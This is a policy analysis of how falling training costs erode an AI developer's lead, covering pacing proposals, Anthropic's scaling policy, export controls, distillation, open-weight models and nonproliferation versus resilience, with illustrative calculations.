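With a gap of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's AI has a 20 per cent chance of working safely. If enmity falls to 0.25 and the gap stays the same, the chance rises to 80 per cent.

Additional teams make the race more dangerous because they narrow the gap between first and second place, which averages *μ*/(*n* + 1). They also raise the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In that case, cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that is above 1, teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* and *e* are both 1.

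| Teams | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that can see a close rival takes more risks. Additional teams usually make the race more dangerous too, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

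Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. Their results support the view that the runner-up matters most, but partly because their model assumes that the race ends when the first team builds its AI. In the model, a tenth team can't build an unsafe one two years later. The model explains the pressure on a leader while the runner-up is close, but not what happens if the leader reaches an agreement with the runner-up and then waits.

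### What a longer pause costs

The strongest reply to the diffusion argument is that a capability level costs the most when it is first reached. If only a few companies can afford the training run, a pause of several months ends when one of them catches up, while the hundreds of poorer actors are still far behind. Amodei's estimates fit this reply. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in November that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

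The reply gets weaker as the pause gets longer. The table uses the same hypothetical capability level, which costs $1 billion to reach at first. It shows what a follower would spend to reach that level after pauses of different lengths, if the cost falls quickly and if it falls slowly.

| Pause | Cost falls tenfold a year | Cost halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | $770 million | $920 million |
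| 2 months (shortest Plan C) | $680 million | $890 million |
| 9 months (longest Plan C) | $180 million | $590 million |
| 1 year (shortest Plan B) | $100 million | $500 million |
| 3 years (longest Plan B) | $1 million | $125 million |

At the fast rate, a one-year stop lets developers with a tenth of the original budget reach the same level of capability. If each tenfold fall in cost also multiplies the number of actors who can afford it by ten, as in the earlier example, the original five become 6 or 7 after six weeks, 28 after nine months and 5,000 after three years. Extending the trend over the ten years of Plan A gives an absurd cost of ten cents. Even so, a ten-year plan clearly can't rely on high training costs to keep others out, so its international agreement would have to cover far more than today's leading developers.

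Open-weight releases can end a pause much earlier than the table implies. On the Epoch index, open-weight models matched OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 after eight to nine months. A company that used all nine months of the longest Plan C could therefore finish its safety work around the time anyone could download a model as capable as the one it had paused to study.

A leader can slow this process by stopping just short of a dangerous level of capability. Followers then have no example to copy and have to pay the full cost of being the first to reach that level. The drawback is that the leader has to study weaker systems, whose behaviour may be a poor guide to that of the dangerous ones.

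Amodei's year or two is longer than his own estimate of the American lead over China, so his plan needs either China's cooperation or a way to slow it down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to protect American models better against theft and unauthorised distillation.

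Some observers think there is more room to slow down than Amodei does. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers China too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead, and expects others to struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also puts the American lead above Amodei's figure, especially if China would have to push the frontier forward by itself. Epoch AI measured an average Chinese lag of seven months, which is closer to Amodei's view, but this measures how fast China follows a moving leader. Mowshowitz argues that China might advance more slowly with nobody to follow.

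The first reactions from governments were discouraging. Romero reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins, and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

### Whether anyone else becomes safer

Suppose that by the end of its pause, the leader can build systems that reach the dangerous level and reliably do what it intends. A careless developer that reaches the same level a year later can still lose control of its own system. The leader's success helps only if that developer uses the leader's methods, or if the leader's trustworthy systems can protect everyone else.

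In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects methods to spread through a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt safety techniques that Anthropic has published and copy practices that attract good staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

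The race model gives the leader one reason to publish safety methods. In its basic form, each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If a new method halved that reduction for every team, the leader could choose a safety level of 2Δ/*e* instead of Δ/*e*, even though the runner-up had the method too. A leader may still keep a method secret if it also makes models more useful to customers, or if publishing it would show attackers how to defeat it.

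Whether a safety method's cost grows with the training run or stays fixed matters as much as how large the cost is. Suppose one method adds 5 per cent to the cost of training compute, which is $50 million for a capability level that costs $1 billion to reach. When the level costs $10 million, the method costs $500,000, and a follower might well pay that. Another method needs a team of specialists and a monitoring system that cost $50 million whatever the size of the training run. The leader would pay the same for either method, but the second would cost the later follower five times as much as training the model.

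Even a cheap safety method has to reach nearly every actor. In the earlier case, 50 actors each had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If a method makes this a hundred times less likely and all 50 use it, the yearly chance that at least one causes a catastrophe falls from about 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent. If five of them don't use it, the chance is about 0.5 per cent, almost all of it from those five. When the cost of the capability has fallen tenfold and there are 500 actors, the same 90 per cent adoption leaves 50 without the method, and the yearly chance is back at about 5 per cent.

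If the developer of an open-weight model used the leader's method, everyone who downloaded the model would benefit without doing anything. People with bad intentions could retrain the model to remove its restraints, as they can with refusals today, but someone who just wants a useful system has no reason to make it harder to control. A capability that spread through downloads would then be less likely to cause accidents than one that spread through many independent training runs.

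The evidence for a race to the top concerns leading companies. After Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, OpenAI made the same promise, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps. Mowshowitz calls the promised access an excellent commitment but writes that neither company has fully delivered it, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. He also objects that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages others to join, and that the safety standard it sets is far too low. Amodei concedes that staying ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company behind the leader can also set an example, though a weaker one.

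Companies that compete for the same engineers and customers have reasons to match each other's practices. A small group that becomes able to afford a dangerous level of capability three years later may not be competing for Anthropic's customers or job applicants, so this pressure would hardly affect it.

### Policies that depend on a lead

Anthropic's main safety policy now depends on its position relative to competitors. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4 from July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the most careless developers would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

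An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
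| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the first case, Anthropic could end its pause when a competitor came close, even if no careless or hostile actor was near the dangerous level. Neither of the first two cases commits Anthropic to delay if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. That may be the usual situation, since the runner-up trailed by around three months or less on the Epoch index in 2025, and the policy doesn't specify how many months count as a significant lead. The third case resembles the race to the top, but it covers only safeguards that are cheap to copy.

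"Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress, with further acceleration likely. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The promise to use a lead for safety therefore takes effect late, possibly when progress is so fast that a lead of the same number of months means a much larger gap in capability.

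GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives another reason for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had reached a higher threshold, because that finding could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence by someone who had pushed for the new version, points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar ones. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher, summarising the change as Anthropic no longer promising to withhold potentially unsafe models if someone else releases one first.

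The policy sets a minimum, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It used that freedom when it held Mythos back from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said in October that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A lead used in this way isn't available at the next dangerous level unless the company pulls ahead again.

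On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay of at least six weeks let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

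He called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the competition is. That is half of a three-month lead, but only about a ninth of the shorter period he thinks would greatly reduce the risk. The fixes also seem to have improved security more than alignment, though better security can lengthen the usable time.

Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify the delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when the work is good enough. But Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. METR's evaluators, who began working with Anthropic in the autumn, might be able to check the dates if they can see training schedules.

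Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude models will come before AI reaches the most dangerous levels. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six of 90 days would total about a year and a half.

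The delay would be shorter than the wait, because the previous model can keep doing research in the meantime. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the previous one, a wait of *w* days sets the company back by *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days. A 14-day wait sets it back less than five days if *k* = 1.5, and nearly 13 if *k* = 10. The rule therefore has little effect while each model is only a modest improvement, and the most effect if progress starts to accelerate sharply.

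Other developers did not stop while Anthropic waited. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

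## Using the lead to keep the capability from others

A leader that pauses to make its own systems safe gains little if a careless developer reaches the same level in the meantime. It could instead use its head start to keep others from reaching that level. It would usually need a government's help, because a company can guard its own model but has no right to inspect anyone else's computers. As the cost of a capability falls, keeping it from others becomes harder even if the law stays the same.

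### Why controls weaken

In Sytsma's framework for RAND, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, the group of actors for whom the capability is worth acquiring grows. A control regime, meaning the laws, inspections and technical barriers that keep a capability from untrustworthy actors, tolerates access by some of this group and has to hold back the rest. The regime fails if holding them back becomes a greater burden than it can sustain.

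A simplified version with invented figures shows how these steps fit together. Let *N*(*c*) be the number of actors who value the capability at more than its cost *c*, *M* the number the regime tolerates, and *k* the yearly expense of holding back one actor. Enforcement then costs

*E* = *k* × (*N*(*c*) − *M*).

Under the growth assumed earlier, there are five actors when the capability costs $1 billion, and ten times as many after each tenfold fall in cost. The regime tolerates the original five and has $200 million a year to hold back the others, at $1 million a year each. When the capability costs $100 million, the regime has to hold back 45 actors, which takes $45 million a year. When it costs $10 million, there are 495 to hold back, which takes $495 million a year. If the cost falls tenfold a year from $1 billion, the budget becomes too small after about 1.6 years.

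Doubling the budget would add less than four months. If the government instead found a monitoring method whose total cost grew only with the square root of the number of actors, the original budget would last 3.9 years. Holding back 10,000 actors would then cost 100 times as much as holding back one. Sytsma therefore recommends investing in enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises.

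Other controls make the capability more expensive to acquire. If a control multiplies the cost by *m*, and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, an actor with a given budget has to wait log *m* / log *r* years longer.

| Effect of the control | Cost falls 2 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the cost | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Multiplies the cost by ten | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |

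A higher cost deters only actors who value the capability at more than the old cost but less than the new one. If a control raises the cost from $3 million to $6 million, a criminal gang that values the capability at $5 million gives up for the time being, while a government that values it at $1 billion pays the extra $3 million.

Sytsma finds that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, two of which policy can influence. The simplified version has its own conditions, which may differ from his: the cost keeps falling, many actors value the capability at more than the new cost, and enforcement costs outgrow the budget. A government can make the capability less attractive by punishing its use, and it can look for cheaper ways to monitor. It has little influence over the falling cost unless it restricts research.

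### Chips and compute thresholds

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make an unusually clear case for indefinite nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy*, according to Toner, who opposes it. They want governments to track AI chips and prevent smuggling, keep the weights (trained parameters) of potentially catastrophic models from rogue actors, and ensure that safeguards stop such actors from using these models. They consider several lines of defence necessary because terrorists armed with AI could do harm on an unprecedented scale.

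Export controls on chips make it harder for actors to train their own models. Buyers can get around the controls by smuggling chips or by renting chips that stay abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US government issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Megaspeed International, which is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia.

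If such controls leave a developer with a tenth of the computing power it would otherwise have, they delay it from reaching a fixed capability level by one to three years at the rates in the table. They do much less against someone who downloads a finished model and needs only a few chips to run it. They also give their targets a reason to find substitutes. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* compares the controls' loss of effect to a half-life: competitors develop replacements, later developers reproduce the main functions at lower cost, and American companies lose sales that would have paid for research.

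Many laws and proposals use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that such rules may quickly go out of date, partly because a system's capabilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. The rules also weaken as the training compute needed for a given capability falls. Suppose a dangerous capability first requires 10²⁶ operations and a law covers every model trained with more than 10²⁵. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then after about two years a new developer can reach that capability without coming under the law. At the 16-fold median rate in MIRI's catch-up study, it can do so after ten months. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but the law would then cover more developers every year, adding to the regulator's burden as Sytsma describes.

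China's government proposed thresholds of its own in October 2026. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the draft would restrict exports of the most advanced Chinese models, with criteria that include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 25 times fewer operations than the draft's threshold. The leaderboard criterion is weak for a different reason, because a model can drop out of the top ten within months while remaining just as capable and dangerous. To track a fixed level of dangerous capability, a regulator would have to test what models can do, including small and cheap ones.

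### Weights, methods and answers

Good security prevents the theft of a model's weights while it holds, but more developers need it as the cost of training falls, even if no developer's security gets worse. If each developer with a dangerous model has a 5 per cent chance per year of having its weights stolen, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft in a given year is 23 per cent with five developers and 92 per cent with fifty. The 45 newcomers would probably also have less to spend on security than the first five.

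A leader can also keep its methods secret, so that followers have to discover them independently. MIRI has proposed going much further, with a treaty that would restrict research on better algorithms. Most controls raise the cost of a capability at a given date, but this treaty would slow the fall in cost. If it slowed the yearly fall from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2, a capability that first cost $1 billion would take ten years to reach $1 million instead of three.

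Such a treaty would be hard to enforce, because researchers can test many ideas on a small scale and write the result on a page. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest past gains appear only in very large runs, researchers would need big computing clusters to confirm the most valuable ideas, and inspectors could watch those clusters. But the treaty could not take back methods already published.

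In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall the US government's failed attempt to restrict encryption. The government imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. The failure turned out well because encryption mainly protects its users, but a similar failure with a technology that favoured attackers could be disastrous.

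Limits on distillation are meant to stop followers from learning from a leader's answers. A writer in Just Security argues that the US government should act because Chinese laboratories use distillation to acquire advanced capabilities without paying for the computing, engineering and safety work behind them, and because those capabilities could reach China's military. In October Anthropic reported distillation attempts on an industrial scale. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company responded by blocking users from editing conversation history, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning, and by separating its models from one another more strictly.

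These defences have to detect a fairly small purchase. The 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distil R1 would cost $60,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million, and a buyer can spread its requests over many accounts. The defences also stop protecting a given level of capability once an open-weight model reaches it, because a follower can then distil that model on its own computers, where no provider can monitor the requests.

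### The American debate over open weights

In June 2026 the US government required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could have access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers. Nobody could have switched them off for everyone if Anthropic had published their weights. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open weights only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

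In July, the American companies Nvidia, Palantir and Meta, among others, signed an open letter warning against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They said such restrictions would undermine competition and drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). The US armed forces may also have an interest in open models. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* cites preliminary evidence that these models could give the Department of Defense a wider choice of suppliers and improve its cybersecurity.

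On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for testing advanced models before release, which left out American open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), which relies on unnamed people quoted in the American press, reports that developers would voluntarily submit only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. An order President Trump signed in June lets the government access certain models during the 30 days before release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

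If the purpose is to prevent diffusion, the plan exempts the wrong models. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall them if a danger is discovered later. In the plan's defence, the most capable open-weight models of 2026 came from China, so an American review would not have covered them anyway. Xinhua adds that open-weight models might also need review if they later make a leap in capability.

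The government has been reluctant to act against the Chinese models directly. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a November Reuters story in Hindustan Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to sanction Chinese developers found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. Officials had not yet punished or restricted any, and were instead considering whether to make American companies disclose which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the three most popular models on the marketplace OpenRouter in October were all Chinese.

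Disclosure might reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers. It would have no effect on a criminal, who can download the same model and has no reason to disclose it.

China's draft export rules could therefore do more to limit open weights than anything the United States has adopted. If the final version requires a licence before a developer can publish the weights of a top model, the main source of powerful downloadable models could disappear. The draft, which was open for public consultation until 15 November, would still let foreigners use certain Chinese AI services through websites, apps and programming interfaces, where the developer can monitor them. As the cost of training falls, however, developers in other countries will be able to publish models at the same level, and China and the United States may no longer be able to prevent it on their own.

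### A shared interest in keeping others out

The United States and China build most of the leading models, and neither wants a terrorist group to have a dangerous one. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes nonproliferation for actors who can't be deterred. For the rivalry between the two countries, it relies on deterrence, with each state holding back from destabilising AI projects because another might sabotage them. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect this standoff to last for decades. They think that while it lasts, states will have a reason to become more transparent and accept verification, because this makes sabotage and pre-emptive attacks less likely.

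In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan suggests ways the two governments could cooperate against such actors. They could agree on minimum safeguards against models helping with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, so that an attacker couldn't switch to the country with the laxer models. They could also share information about people who try to misuse models, and set up emergency channels in case a group disguises an attack on one country as the work of the other. In a reply to Chan, Qi Haotian argues that cooperation is feasible if it focuses on specific dangers, starts with small steps, and does not hold back poorer countries' development.

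Another Chinese contributor, Zheng Lefeng, considers cooperation between the two countries necessary but far from sufficient. Nuclear nonproliferation worked partly because governments could control scarce materials and hold institutions on their territory responsible for them. AI is cheaper, easier to copy and already in wide commercial use, so attackers will look for the least regulated system anywhere. Zheng would have the two countries first agree on red lines, then extend them through the United Nations.

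Some doubt that the two powers would keep even a narrow agreement. In an article for the NIPP (2026), Dodge and Hochberg argue that China has repeatedly accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid their obligations, so regulation would probably disadvantage the United States more than China. Agreements against terrorists may be easier to keep than trade agreements, since a government that let a dangerous model spread would endanger its own cities. But a government could use a shared safeguard as a pretext to slow its rival.

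Verification is another obstacle, and Koonin (2026) thinks it makes enforcing AI controls fundamentally different from enforcing earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable", because people can copy weights instantly and train models in secret, whereas enriching uranium takes large plants. This overstates the problem for the biggest training runs, which need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Toner thinks features in chip firmware could help verify an agreement between the United States and China, though she is pessimistic about using them against terrorists. As training becomes more efficient, a smaller share of dangerous runs will need a computing cluster large enough for inspectors to notice.

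### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan consider nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. They fear that one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat it, and that the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences. They would rather spread protection across society through resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

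Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is computer security. When worms began to spread through the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage, companies tested software automatically, paid people who reported flaws and improved how they delivered fixes. Governments didn't ration computers. Programs that find flaws at a scale no human can match have been freely available for years, and defenders used them too. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, since 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites, and that AI may again upset the balance between attackers and defenders. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, which lack the security staff of a technology company.

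Kapoor and Narayanan also regard strict nonproliferation as a threat to liberty. To enforce it, a government would have to license new releases and control both open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones. They ask where its supporters would stop, and whether they would also restrict the movement of researchers. In their view, such measures respond to predicted harms, burden companies that haven't caused any harm, and often rely on emergency powers that bypass democratic control. Open research would also suffer, because outside scientists can't study or improve a model whose weights they aren't allowed to have.

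Another objection is that the regime gives power to whoever keeps the capability. It has to decide which actors to tolerate, and a smaller group leaves fewer weights to guard but has more power over everyone else. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* criticises companies' growing practice of restricting access to models in the name of security. It also describes how the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If only one government and a few companies may have the most capable systems, outsiders can do little to resist the misuse of those systems. Dividing control over each permitted system among several institutions would reduce this danger, though not for people in countries that have no share in that control.

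The case for resilience is weaker for harms that leave no time to recover. A country can't undo a pandemic the way a hospital restores its files from a backup, and nobody knows how society would adapt to an AI system beyond human control. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the American government has done little to build resilience, partly because that requires many agencies and legislators to act together, while a president can impose restrictions alone. Even if resilience works better in principle, it may not be in place when a capability spreads.

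### Delay, and what an attacker still needs

Supporters of controls can reply that the controls need not last, and Toner agrees. She thinks many advocates of nonproliferation actually want to delay open releases by a year or two, prevent the theft of American models and give defenders time, which is close to her own position. In her view, they harm their case by arguing as if they wanted to stop terrorists forever, when some of them are at least as worried about AI takeover and expect it soon. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept mild measures that give defenders more time, such as voluntary tests before release.

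The disagreement is then about how much intrusion the added months justify. A test before release delays a company by a few weeks and can help defenders prepare. Controls on gaming cards would affect millions of ordinary buyers and might add little delay, because an attacker could rent a server instead. Even a control that imposes little burden is wasteful if nobody uses the delay, for example because a program's maintainers lack the staff to fix the flaws they already know about.

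Sytsma recommends using the time to protect the other inputs needed to cause harm with an AI capability, which may stay scarce and controllable after the models no longer are. As AI improves, the model gets cheaper but the other inputs don't. Suppose a biological attack requires a laboratory, materials and skilled people costing $5 million in total. If the model's cost falls from $10 million to $1 million, the cost of the attack falls from $15 million to $6 million, but it stays at $5 million even if the model becomes free. The number of possible attackers therefore levels off, and a government can reduce it by making the materials harder to obtain, without restricting the models.

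For biology, Michael O'Hanlon, who contributed to the same collection as Chan, mentions checks on people who want to use advanced equipment for making DNA and RNA. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening orders, keeping records of who has dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI to find gaps in these checks. Such measures would also work against an attacker who used no AI.

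The same approach offers less protection against cyberattacks, because an attacker with a capable model may need only an internet connection and a target with an unpatched flaw. It offers the least protection against accidental loss of control, which requires little besides hardware, and hardware is the input that efficiency gains make less scarce. *x* may also fall if AI learns to replace skilled laboratory workers or finds a method that uses common materials.

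### One leader policing everyone

The most ambitious plan is for a leader to use its advantage to stop every other actor from reaching the dangerous level. Suppose each actor outside the permitted group makes one attempt, and the leader detects and stops 99 per cent of attempts. The leader would have a 95 per cent chance of stopping all of them if there were five, 61 per cent if there were 50, and less than 1 per cent if there were 500. To keep a 95 per cent chance against 5,000, it could miss only about one attempt in 100,000.

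More capable AI might make such precision possible, for instance by examining far more records than human inspectors could. It would also let the leader watch everyone, which critics of concentrated power fear. Monitoring is cheaper and less intrusive where many actors depend on a few suppliers. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so a government can register them as they leave the factory instead of searching for them later. This works for new chips and large training runs, but less well for chips already sold and for capability levels that a small cluster can reach.

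The leader will also need partners. A study in War on the Rocks examines how two rival powers might warn each other of dangerous AI projects. It notes that a real system would depend on the other states that host chips, cloud services and training capacity. To inspect computers in those states without their permission, the leader would have to threaten or attack them.

An agreement is easiest to reach while few actors have the capability, but the leader may want it least at that point. According to the same study, a leader with a large and lasting advantage has little reason to join a monitoring system that would weaken that advantage. The leader may change its mind if it considers the danger from later actors. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between states as a series of games. When the model includes accumulating risks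 such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, those risks can create conditions in which states cooperate on nonproliferation.

A leader that recognises this risk early has far fewer parties to deal with. If costs fall tenfold a year, as in the enforcement example, an agreement would have to cover five developers when the leader reaches the dangerous level and 500 two years later.
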